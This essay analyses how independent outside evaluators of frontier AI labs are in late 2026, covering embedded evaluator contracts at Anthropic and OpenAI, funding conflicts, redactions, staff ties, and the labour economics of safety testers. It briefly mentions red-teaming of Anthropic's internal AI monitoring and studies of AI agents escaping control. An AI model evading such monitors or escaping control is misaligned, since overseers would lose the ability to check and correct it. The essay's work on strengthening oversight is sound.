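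All of these arrangements leave the decision with people who have a duty to the company, whereas Gujarat's factories lost their say over who checked them and what the checkers earned. A system closer to Gujarat's would charge every AI company a fee and let an outside body assign and pay the testers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission already pays its resident inspectors roughly this way.

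## Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI, autumn 2026

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI let evaluators from other organizations work inside their offices, much as governments post examiners inside banks. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, because the AI company doesn't set the evaluators' raises or grant them shares. But the companies still choose the evaluators, decide what they may see and can decline to invite them back.

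### From the September pledges to the contracts

Dario Amodei was the first to promise embedded evaluators, in a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He asked every leading AI company to give a team of outsiders "ongoing, employee-like access", and said Anthropic would do so whatever its rivals did. The evaluators would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess models during training. Amodei suggested the nonprofit METR and cited bank supervisors as a precedent. Gyges (2026) quotes the passage at the top of a hostile essay, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, and answers no. Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI on September 12, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

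In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the companies promised the US government that they would partner with independent auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). This is vaguer than a promise to embed evaluators, because a company could keep it without having any evaluators work in its offices.

Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator on September 18. On October 15 it announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the team's six members use Anthropic's equipment and workspace. METR had sent people into AI companies before, but for shorter and narrower jobs. In one, a staff member spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring, according to METR.

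OpenAI followed on November 16 with four "embedded assessors", as *Our first phase of embedded assessments* calls them: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a nonprofit research lab) and Goodfire (a company that studies what happens inside AI models). OpenAI presented this as fulfilling the White House Accord. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI did not mention Altman's stronger promise, and suspects that the company was backing away from it.

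The table compares three of the contracts.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | METR | Apollo Research | Transluce |
| Payment from the AI company | No cash, but free use of models | Market rate, under Apollo's usual policy | None, though OpenAI covers computing costs |
| Length | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
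| Shares in the AI company | Evaluators should hold none | Anyone with a financial interest stands aside | OpenAI screens staff for conflicts of interest |
| Access | "Employee-like" | Agreed areas, and employees on an approved list | A handful of models and selected tests |
| Redaction | Anthropic may remove sensitive information | OpenAI may ask to remove confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavorable | OpenAI may ask to remove non-public information, and bars results on unreleased models |
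| How it ends | Anthropic can withdraw access at will, in Gyges' account | Fixed end date | Fixed end date, with a fuller assessment intended for early 2027 |
| Remedy against obstruction or retaliation | METR may say whether redactions affected its findings | Apollo may describe the limits on its work in public | Transluce may publish what OpenAI refused, and appeal to a board committee |

OpenAI's contracts did not include Altman's "employee-like access". Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. In September, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) had argued that outside testing needs access equivalent to an employee's, because dangers such as the Hugging Face attack arise long before a model is finished. Seven weeks later, Apollo accepted "scoped rules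 of access", as its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls them.

METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers misbehavior in a single training run, the company's largest of its type so far. METR sets its own priorities within that run.

OpenAI has responded to critics that nobody has yet set standards for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The relationships may well deepen, since Transluce already has an agreement in principle for broader access in 2027.

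The short terms are a handicap, though. If a newcomer needs six months to learn how an AI company works, as assumed earlier for inspectors, Transluce's staff will leave about a quarter of the way through that period and Apollo's two-thirds of the way through. Nobody will become too comfortable in six weeks, but a short contract also means that the evaluator needs the company's goodwill again almost immediately.

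### The Forum's five conditions

On September 18, the day Anthropic named Accenture, a group called the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter with more than 100 signatories. They included the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, Daniel Kokotajlo and Miles Brundage, who had both left OpenAI, and Rumman Chowdhury, who had led Twitter's ethics team. Staff from METR, Transluce and SecureBio (another of Anthropic's evaluators) also signed, so the letter is partly a list of terms that evaluators wanted for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks for the following:

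1. Evaluators are independent and control what they write. No AI company owns or governs them, has other significant business with them or pays them according to what they find.
2. Each company embeds several organizations with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree with one another and with its staff.
3. Evaluators disclose their methods, findings and terms, and can speak to the board without a filter. The company may redact only for a limited time and for specific reasons, such as security or trade secrets.
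4. Companies do not retaliate against evaluators over unflattering findings. Protection should cover lawsuits, and evaluators need funding that continues even if a company dislikes the result.
5. Evaluators get the same access as the company's own senior risk staff, including private conversations with employees.

OpenAI does reasonably well on the second condition, because it chose four organizations, and badly on the fifth. Its contract with Transluce partly meets the third. Transluce will send its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can take complaints directly to the committee. OpenAI's own safety staff have to persuade a research executive before a disagreement reaches the committee, so this may be the most useful clause in the contract. OpenAI also gives up little by agreeing to it, since the committee has to keep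 the company's secrets anyway.

The fourth condition matters most for an evaluator's independence, and Transluce's published terms contain nothing equivalent. Transluce is allowed to complain publicly if OpenAI refuses a request, but OpenAI does not promise to invite it back. The ban on retaliation in California's SB 53 doesn't help either, because it protects a developer's own employees.

A company could reasonably object to a stronger rule, because a contract that forbade it from dropping evaluators would protect careless or incompetent ones as well as brave ones. A compromise would be to let the company end a posting only if it gives a written reason, which the evaluator could publish and contest.

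### Free tokens, a billion-dollar contract and a $5 billion bid

METR takes no money from AI companies. It says it is funded by donations, with a small part of its income coming from a contract with the European AI Office. It also refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies, or made at their direction. It does accept free use of the companies' models, in amounts it describes as significant, for evaluations, research and engineering.

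Gyges argues that METR isn't independent, because its free tokens are what AI companies sell and are worth millions of dollars. An evaluator has to run a model to test it, so giving it free tokens for testing is no worse than letting an accountant use the client's meeting room. Tokens for METR's other research are closer to a gift, but METR could probably do without them. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. If the tokens were worth $5 million a year (an invented figure), those commitments would cover them for 14 years, provided METR spent the money on nothing else.

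Only Anthropic can give METR access to Anthropic's unreleased models and internal records, whereas a donor can replace a lost grant. This gives Anthropic leverage over METR that it would keep even if METR paid full price for every token.

Gyges also traces METR's funding. Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, gets most of its money from investors in Anthropic. It funded the organization that METR split off from. Gyges concedes that METR has mostly cut that tie, but METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND Corporation program that Coefficient Giving had paid for. Gyges suspects that everyone expected the money to reach METR but admits to having no proof. METR's stated rule against donations from lab employees would not stop an outside investor in Anthropic from giving. This influence seems weaker than the need for access, since METR has many other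 donors and an investor would have to care more about Anthropic's share price than about the cause they were funding.

Accenture's position is much more awkward. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the work, and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture is also the largest corporate user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. Before the evaluation deal, Anthropic (2025) had announced a joint business group with Accenture and said that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude. An Accenture evaluator who found a serious fault in Claude would be criticizing a product that colleagues recommend to clients.

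This breaks the Forum's rule against other significant business with the company. It may still satisfy Anthropic's own test, under which evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally, because Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client. But audit firms before the Enron scandal were also large, and a firm that can survive losing a client may still want to avoid it.

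Anthropic conceded part of the point in the Accenture announcement, saying that the money should come from a pool or from the government and that it was paying directly because neither arrangement existed. The Gujarat experiment, which paid auditors from a central pool, supports the first claim. But the experiment also assigned auditors at random, and Anthropic could have copied that without waiting for a government, by asking a third party to pick from a list of qualified firms.

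Apollo takes nearly the opposite view from METR about money. It thinks evaluators should earn a fair market price, as they do in older industries. According to Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it refuses fees that depend on the result, as well as other grants or investments from organizations it evaluates. A fixed fee does not directly reward a lenient finding, but it still leaves an incentive for leniency because the client can give the next contract to someone else. METR needs access again next year just as Apollo needs fees, so the two policies may differ less in practice than on paper.

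None of these rules covers the conflict at Goodfire. According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down because it thought it could be more valuable on its own. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favor, but OpenAI or a rival could make another offer. Suppose a Goodfire employee owns 0.1 percent of the company, which would be worth $5 million in such a sale, and thinks there is a 10 percent chance that OpenAI will try again. If a harsh report halved that chance, it would cost the employee $250,000 on average. The employee would still pass any test that covered only OpenAI shares, because they own none.

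Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. OpenAI doesn't really present Goodfire as an outside judge, and Mowshowitz says the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. Such work can be valuable, but counting Goodfire among four independent assessors makes the program look more independent than it is.

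### Friends, former colleagues and future employers

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares the Constellation office in Berkeley with some lab staff. Gyges quotes this admission and thinks it too mild, arguing that an accountant who had lived with or dated people at a client could not audit that client, and that an accountant whose managers had such a history with the client's managers should not either. Gyges also mentions Holden Karnofsky, who once ran Coefficient Giving and appears in the acknowledgments of some early METR work. Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

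Staff also move between evaluators and labs. Beth Barnes of METR once worked at OpenAI, and Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team for METR in August 2026. Mikita Balesni moved from Apollo to OpenAI, which later fired him.

Gyges concludes that METR was never meaningfully independent and accuses Amodei of a malicious lie. The evidence doesn't support the accusation, since Amodei may believe that METR is the best available evaluator. But the conflict of interest is real. An accounting firm can recruit from thousands of people with no connection to a given client, whereas very few people can assess a frontier model, and most of them learned how in the same few places. Independence rules as strict as those for accountants might leave Anthropic with evaluators who have no friends at the company but don't know what to look for.

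The shared background probably also has two opposing effects. METR's staff mostly took the job because they fear losing control of AI, so they may lean toward caution, as Prendergast's model suggests a checker of eager product teams should. But they may find it hard to suspect people they know and like, so they could judge the general danger to be severe and still be lenient when assessing whether a friend's safeguard works.

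The effect of hoping for a future job is easier to quantify. Suppose an evaluator has no shares in a lab but has a 30 percent chance of someday getting a job there that would pay $1 million more in total than the alternative. That chance is worth $300,000. If a harsh report had a 50 percent chance of destroying it, writing the report would have an expected cost of $150,000. If the report had a 5 percent chance of changing the company's decision, the evaluator would write it only if the change was worth more than $3 million to them. The threshold for the hypothetical employee in the starting case was $4.2 million, so with these invented numbers, using an evaluator employed outside the lab lowers the threshold by less than a third.

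The Forum has a detailed standard for evaluators, AEF-1, which Transluce will use to document its working conditions at OpenAI. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) finds that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. Bak-Coleman also argues that the standard is lenient about ties through family and friends, lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and cannot address a company's power to grant or refuse future access.

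Pending job offers would be the simplest gap to close. A contract could require evaluators to report any approach from the company and bar them from joining it for a year after the posting. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. These terms would burden evaluators, who have few other employers to choose from, and might put some people off the job.

Gyges' complaint about numbers is harder to answer. METR has told the press it has about 35 employees, and Anthropic had about 5,300 when its shares began trading. Six embedded evaluators works out to one for roughly every 880 Anthropic employees. The Federal Aviation Administration had one engineer for every 65 of Boeing's unit members and still could not keep up. METR doesn't need to watch everyone at Anthropic, but with six people it has to rely heavily on the company to point out what matters.

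### Talking to employees

Embedded evaluators are supposed to benefit from casual conversation. If a colleague mentions over lunch that a test gave odd results, for example, the evaluator can ask to see them. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots." By her reading, only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed able to talk to staff, and none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

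Apollo may speak freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

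These rules would make a worried employee hesitate to contact Apollo. Someone who is not on the list can hardly raise a concern in confidence, because OpenAI is likely to find out. OpenAI had fired Tomek Korbak only weeks earlier, citing how he had communicated with METR, and no US whistleblower law clearly covers a conversation with a private evaluator.

The list also helps the people on it, who at least know they may talk to Apollo. OpenAI can point out, too, that evaluators are a security risk. METR disclosed two security incidents in August 2026, including the theft of a key that gave access to public models, though it believes the attackers got nothing sensitive.

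A better rule would keep the list for technical secrets but let any employee report a safety concern to an assessor without OpenAI's knowledge. The assessor could then look for independent evidence, which Apollo's contract already allows it to publish, subject to redaction.

### METR's November report on Anthropic

On November 5 METR published its first major findings since its team moved in, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters because safety work may not keep up if a company improves its models very quickly. Most of the METR staff involved judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3 would not have surprised them.

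In its public Risk Report in August, Anthropic said that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version called it plausible that the overall factor exceeded two. METR calculated from the private report that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

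METR also disagreed with Anthropic about a formal threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning line. If an employee had raised the same concern in an internal comment, the public would probably never have heard about it. METR could publish its view, and Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic has no veto over METR's conclusions.

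Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been removed and to say whether its findings depended on it. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

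Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, whom Brinsa identifies as the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, agreed that the redactions made the work harder to check. The stated reason is plausible, because a detailed account of how a company doubled its rate of progress would be useful to its rivals. But Anthropic could give the same reason for removing almost any embarrassing finding on the subject, and no outsider can check how it applied that reason here.

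METR's earlier work suggests that heavy redaction isn't inevitable. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, said that no further redacted information had been important to its conclusions, except where noted. That report dealt with the danger of AI agents escaping control inside companies, a subject with fewer commercial secrets.

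If readers can't see the evidence, they have to trust METR, so its social ties and need for access matter much more. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had warned about relying on opaque judgment before the report came out. In Cotra (2026), *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, she argues that the science of losing control of AI is too young for "verifying" or "auditing" to mean much, because companies rarely make standard claims that anyone could check. An accountant can sign off accounts without publishing every invoice because the accountant applied rules that everyone knows, but METR had no such rules.

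The November report is only a partial test of embedding, and a finding that threatened a launch would be a harder one. METR's access for this assessment ran from August 12 to October 29, and Anthropic announced the employee-like arrangement with two of those eleven weeks left. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, though METR got more than it had expected. This is also a single report, published when Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and had promised openness.

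### Government staff as embedded evaluators

Amodei compares the evaluators to bank supervisors without mentioning that bank supervisors work for the state. A bank can't remove its supervisors, but Anthropic can remove METR's staff, and Gyges objects that the staff know this.

Governments could instead second their own specialists to AI companies, most obviously from the UK's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Public money already reaches the embedded evaluators indirectly, because the UK institute helps fund METR. A government evaluator could also read evidence that a company withholds from the public and pass it to officials who are legally required to keep it secret. Someone outside the company could then check the conclusion, although the public still could not see the evidence.

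Pay is the main obstacle. In 2025 the UK institute advertised research jobs at up to about £145,000 (roughly $190,000), and most US federal salaries are capped just below $200,000. The hypothetical lab tester in the earlier examples earns $600,000, which over three years is about $1.2 million more than the top British salary, excluding any shares. Jasmine Wang, for example, moved from the UK institute to OpenAI in 2025. A government that pays a third of the lab rate will lose many of its best people to the labs, and those who stay may write their reports with a possible lab job in mind.

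Paying six evaluators $600,000 each would cost $3.6 million a year, or about 0.005 percent of Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026. A fee on AI companies could easily cover that, as fees on nuclear plants cover their inspectors. But a government would have to accept paying some technical staff far more than the officials who manage them.

In November, Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the law require evaluators inside frontier labs. Such a law could answer Gyges' objection that a company can opt out of its own oversight. How the evaluators are appointed and paid would matter more than the requirement itself, as it did for Gujarat's compulsory audits.

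## If one organization employed nearly all the safety experts

Most of the people who left AI companies in the earlier cases had somewhere else to go. Jan Leike moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, Joe Benton from Anthropic to METR, and Samy Bengio from Google to Apple. But a safety tester who fell out with their employer might have to find a different occupation if a single project did nearly all advanced AI development, whether because one company had pulled far ahead, several had merged, or a government had pooled their work.

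### How a single employer sets pay

Economists call a labor market with only one employer, or very few, a monopsony. The usual example is a mining town with one mine. Where many employers compete, one that pays staff much less than they contribute will lose them to another, but a monopsonist can underpay its staff and keep most of them.

The standard formula for pay is

w = m × e / (1 + e)

Here w is the wage, m is the income one more worker adds for the employer, and e measures how readily workers leave when pay falls. If a 1 percent pay cut eventually reduces the employer's staff by 5 percent, e is 5.

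The formula comes from the cost of hiring one more person. Suppose a project employs 100 testers at $500,000 each and pays everyone the same. If e is 1, the project has to raise everyone's pay by 1 percent to attract a 101st tester. The newcomer costs about $500,000 and the raises for the other 100 cost another $500,000, so the project hires only if the newcomer contributes at least $1 million. Testers are therefore paid half of what they contribute. If e is 9, a raise of 0.11 percent is enough and costs only about $56,000, so testers are paid 90 percent of what they contribute.

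Nobody seems to have estimated e for safety researchers. A merger of the leading labs would lower it, and hiring people who are drawn to the mission probably does too, because they are slower to leave for higher pay. The formula also has two weaknesses here. First, AI companies bargain separately with their most prized researchers, so they can match one person's outside offer without raising everyone's pay. Second, m is the tester's value to the employer, which may look small if the tester's best work delays a product.

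### Why the effect on speech is larger

The lack of other employers would do more harm than lower salaries, because a tester who was fired would lose more. A tester earning $500,000 instead of $900,000 would still be well paid, and the lower salary wouldn't stop anyone from reporting a danger.

The hypothetical tester in the earlier examples earned $600,000 and had a threshold for objecting of $4.2 million when the next best job paid $400,000. Now suppose there is only one project, the best remaining job is ordinary programming at $250,000, and the pay gap lasts ten years instead of three because no other employer needs the tester's specialty. Dismissal would then cost the tester $3.5 million in pay and $1.5 million in unvested shares, and the threshold would rise to $10 million.

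If the project used its position as the main employer to hold down pay, its staff would have less to lose by speaking up. Cutting the tester's salary to $400,000 would lower the pay at risk to $1.5 million and the threshold to $6 million. An employer that wanted silence would pay more than it had to, and a project with a monopoly's profits or a government's budget could afford to.

The tester would probably also be at greater risk of being fired. OpenAI has some reason to hesitate before firing a researcher, because a rival may gain that person's skills, but a sole project would have no rival to worry about. It also probably wouldn't take a threat to resign very seriously if everyone knew the tester had nowhere else to go.

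A lab's rivals can also reward people for criticizing it, because a company that advertises its caution has a commercial reason to hire its competitors' critics. Fortune (2025) suggests that Anthropic's commitment to safety helped it attract engineers, and gives the example of Leike, who criticized OpenAI before joining Anthropic.

### The OpenAI staff revolt of November 2023

By the end of the Monday after OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, 747 of the company's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit and join Microsoft unless the three directors holding out resigned and reversed the decision, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). According to the letter, quoted in City AM's *OpenAI employees threaten mass exodus unless board resigns*, Microsoft had offered every one of them a job in a new research unit under Altman and Greg Brockman.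 *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent* (Jones, 2023) reported that Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, was also trying to recruit OpenAI's staff.

Microsoft's offer of jobs made the staff's threat to leave credible. Without it, most of the staff could only have threatened to leave for different employers or give up the work. The threat could work even if they didn't want the jobs. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023) relays a Business Insider report that staff disliked the idea of joining Microsoft, which they thought slow and bureaucratic. But the directors could hardly count on staff turning the jobs down, and they could not have run OpenAI with the 23 people who hadn't signed the letter.

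The staff's power helped Altman because their best alternatives depended on him. He was going to lead the unit that Microsoft had promised them. The pending tender offer, due to end at the beginning of December, also seemed to depend on him. Fortune (2023) reported that the money had not yet been transferred and that the deal was "as good as dead" without Altman. Thrive Capital, which was leading the purchase, was proceeding on the assumption that it could lure him back, according to South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. The directors had nothing comparable to offer. Fortune's writer also understood that a venture capital firm had helped draft the staff letter. Ilya Sutskever signed the letter even though he had voted to remove Altman.

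A tester who objects to a release can't expect this kind of support. No rival will offer jobs to the whole company over one disputed test, and colleagues who own shares may want the release to go ahead.

If OpenAI had been the only serious AI project in 2023, its directors might well have held out. Competition let the staff threaten to leave, and they used that threat against the board, the one body that could overrule the chief executive. A single project would therefore weaken individual testers but could strengthen a board that was willing to use its position.

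### Where safety experts work now

No single employer has most of the safety experts today, though the available counts are poor. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimated that about 600 people worldwide worked full-time on technical safety, based on team pages, LinkedIn and published research. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, March 2026) said that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* summarizes Olson's figures for four companies.

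| Employer | *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* | Olson's count, as Mentat reports it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15 | About 200 |
| Anthropic | 40 | Not given separately |
| Google DeepMind | 30 | Not given separately |
| xAI | Not listed | 2 or 3 |
| These four together | 85 | About 373, or 3.4% of their staff |
| UK AI Security Institute | 50 | Outside the count |
| METR | 31 | Outside the count |
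| Apollo Research | 19 | Outside the count |
| Whole field | About 600 | Outside the count |

The two figures for OpenAI differ by a factor of 13, so the counts must define safety work very differently. The 2025 analysis covers people who do technical safety research full time, and its author conceded that it might undercount the labs. Olson's definition is unclear and may include content moderators and policy writers. By the 2025 count, the companies employ 85 people, about 14 percent of the field. Replacing those 85 with Olson's 373 and leaving the rest of the field unchanged raises the share to 42 percent, which is probably too high because it mixes a broad count with a narrow one.

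The companies could settle this by publishing their safety headcounts, but they mostly don't. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute asked them how many technical staff worked on their safety teams. Only Z.ai, a Chinese company, gave a number (more than 10). OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams without saying how large they were.

Headcounts also make the job market for testers look more open than it is. University researchers can study models that anyone may download, but outsiders need the developer's permission to test a model before release. This includes the staff of METR, Apollo and the UK institute, which together employ about 100 people on the 2025 count. A handful of companies already control most jobs in pre-release testing, either as employers or by deciding who gets access.

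Researchers in general still move easily between those companies. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports Zeki Data's figures on research and advanced-engineering staff. Of those who left Google DeepMind over 12 months, 25 percent went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI. If the four companies had been one project, that 60 percent would have had to go somewhere else. Zeki didn't separate out safety staff, who may move less freely.

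### Non-compete terms in Britain and California

A noncompete clause can give an employer some monopsony power even where rivals exist. London-based Google DeepMind reportedly bars some researchers from joining competitors for six to 12 months after they leave. The company pays them during this period, known as garden leave. Some senior researchers get a full year, according to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent ‘In Despair’ Reportedly About Google DeepMind’s Noncompete Rules* (2025). Google defends the terms as standard.

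Someone on garden leave keeps their income, so the terms are much milder than dismissal, but their knowledge goes out of date. A tester who sits out a year may return to find two generations of models they have never worked with, and prospective employers know this.

California law voids nearly all non-compete agreements with employees. That helps staff in San Francisco move between OpenAI and Anthropic, although confidentiality agreements still bind them. DeepMind's employment terms evidently delay departures more than they prevent them. According to Zeki, in mid-2023 the lab hired about 12 researchers and engineers for every one who left, but in the third quarter of 2026 it hired only about two. However, some of those who left will have worked in places where the terms didn't apply.

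If a single project employed nearly all the safety experts, a ban on non-competes would do little, because a tester who left would have no competitor to join. Contract terms that kept former staff from working for outside evaluators or regulators would matter more. Cooling-off periods would also need care. An evaluator barred from joining one lab for a year can still work at others if several are hiring, but with only one project, the same ban would rule out most jobs in the profession.

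### The July 2026 letter as collective leverage

Staff with no other employer to move to could still act together. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July letter on slowing AI development, is the largest recent example of organizing across AI companies. Willison (2026) reports that it had 1,171 signatures in an early version and 1,324 within days. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes figures from Andrew Trask comparing an early tally with the number of employees on LinkedIn.

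| Company | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google, including DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The shares would be higher among researchers, since the totals presumably include sales staff, lawyers and others. Still, 3.3 percent is far below the 97 percent of OpenAI's staff who signed in November 2023.

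The letter put little pressure on employers. Its signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI development. They demanded nothing of the companies and didn't threaten to quit. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories included senior executives, among them Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist. Both companies then endorsed the letter. An employee who signs a letter alongside the boss takes little risk, so the number of signatures is weak evidence of how many would oppose a release that the boss wanted.

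Staff at rival companies can organize quickly, and each person is less likely to be fired when more people join. Suppose an employer would dismiss at most five people over a protest. If ten people object, their average risk of losing their job is at most 50 percent. If 350 object, it is at most about 1.4 percent. Most disputes over a safety test involve a few people with access to the results, so their risk is closer to that of the group of ten.

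Some collective action requires several companies. Earlier in 2026, after Anthropic rejected an arrangement with the Pentagon, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter urging limits on military AI. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* quotes their view that officials were trying to divide the companies: "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand." A government dealing with a single project wouldn't need to divide anyone, because it would have to win over only one group of executives.

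Workers have traditionally responded to a monopsony by unionizing, and DeepMind's British staff voted to do so, according to Fortune's *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize* (2026). A union contract could require the employer to prove misconduct to an outside arbitrator before dismissing anyone, which would protect a lone tester even if no rival were hiring. But a union answers to its majority, and most staff may side with the executives, as they did in the OpenAI revolt.

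### Jobs and savings that survive dismissal

If testers can no longer find an outside option in the job market, someone could create one for them. The table shows how three possible remedies would affect the hypothetical tester, who still has a 10 percent chance of being dismissed and a 5 percent chance of changing the decision.

| Invented case | Pay lost after dismissal | Tester objects if the change is worth more than |
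|---|---|---|
| Several rival labs | $600,000 | $4.2 million |
| One project, next best job at $250,000 | $3.5 million | $10 million |
| One project, right to return to a government job at $190,000 | $3.5 million | $10 million |
| One project, funded outside post at $450,000 | $1.5 million | $6 million |
| Funded outside post, and the tester keeps all shares on dismissal | $1.5 million | $3 million |

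Funding posts outside the project would help most with pay. At $1 million a year each, including equipment and support, 100 posts would cost $100 million a year, which a $2.5 billion endowment could cover indefinitely by spending 4 percent annually. The money may exist. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that its nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, had committed $25 billion to curing disease and to technical work on AI resilience, and would invest at least the first $1 billion within a year of March 2026. The purposes include independent testing.

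But one of OpenAI's cofounders, Wojciech Zaremba, leads the Foundation's resilience work, and a tester wouldn't feel much safer if the project's own nonprofit paid for their fallback job. The donor would have to hand over the endowment permanently, to trustees the project couldn't choose. The posts would also need access to the project's models, because without it a dismissed tester would keep a salary but couldn't do the same work.

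Under a right to return, a university or government agency keeps a post open for someone who goes to work for the project. This is cheap because most people won't use the right. It makes no difference in the table, since government pay is so low that the tester would earn more as a programmer. But the calculation doesn't include the value of staying in the field, and a tester who cares more about that than about money might value the right highly.

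Whether staff could rely on this right would depend on its terms. Leave that expires after two years would not protect a tester in their third year. The right would also need to cover people whom the project accuses of misconduct, as OpenAI accused the three safety researchers it fired. If a government ran the project, a government agency might not be a safe place to return to, since the same ministers might oversee both. A university would usually be safer, unless it relied on the project for grants or computing power.

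Portable pensions and equity would protect the savings a tester would otherwise lose when dismissed. The project could pay into a pension held by an outside trustee and let all shares vest when it dismisses someone. It would reasonably want an exception for people who sell its secrets, and an arbitrator could decide those cases. Keeping the shares would by itself lower the threshold only from $10 million to $7 million, because most of the loss is future pay. Combined with a funded post, it would leave the tester freer to object than when rival labs were hiring.

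### When a sole employer needs its experts

The opposite view is that scarce experts have power over any employer, even a sole one, because it can't replace them. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) gives some evidence that researchers have this power now. Brockman dropped plans to give another $25 million to a political group that favors the AI industry, after some researchers had openly criticized it. Employees say they helped push OpenAI from resisting regulation toward working with state lawmakers. A source close to the Trump administration complained that the researchers had "neutered" the company.

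Curi also reports that executives were adapting to public anger and a run of safety incidents, so researchers can't take all the credit. She attributes the researchers' leverage to a shortage of top talent and to bidding between companies, which drove some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. A single project would end the bidding but not the shortage. Whether the shortage gave safety staff any power would depend on what the project lost when they stopped work.

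Suppose 50 testers earning $600,000 a year each refuse to work, the project can't legally release a model without their signatures, and each week of delay costs it $100 million. The testers together lose about $577,000 a week in pay. The project loses more than 170 times as much, so it has a strong reason to settle. If it can release the model without them, as OpenAI and Anthropic can today, the stoppage costs it almost nothing in the short run. Researchers who improve models have this bargaining power even without a legal requirement, because progress slows when they leave.

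The testers would also need to act together, have enough savings to hold out, and be hard to replace within a few months. Money from earlier share sales would help them hold out. A lone objector would not meet the first condition, which may be why OpenAI could dismiss three people in the same week that Curi was describing a rebellion.

A sole project would also lose less from a delay than a company with rivals does, because its customers couldn't go elsewhere. Its leaders could therefore afford to wait for a test result, which is a real argument for having one project, but they could also wait out a strike.

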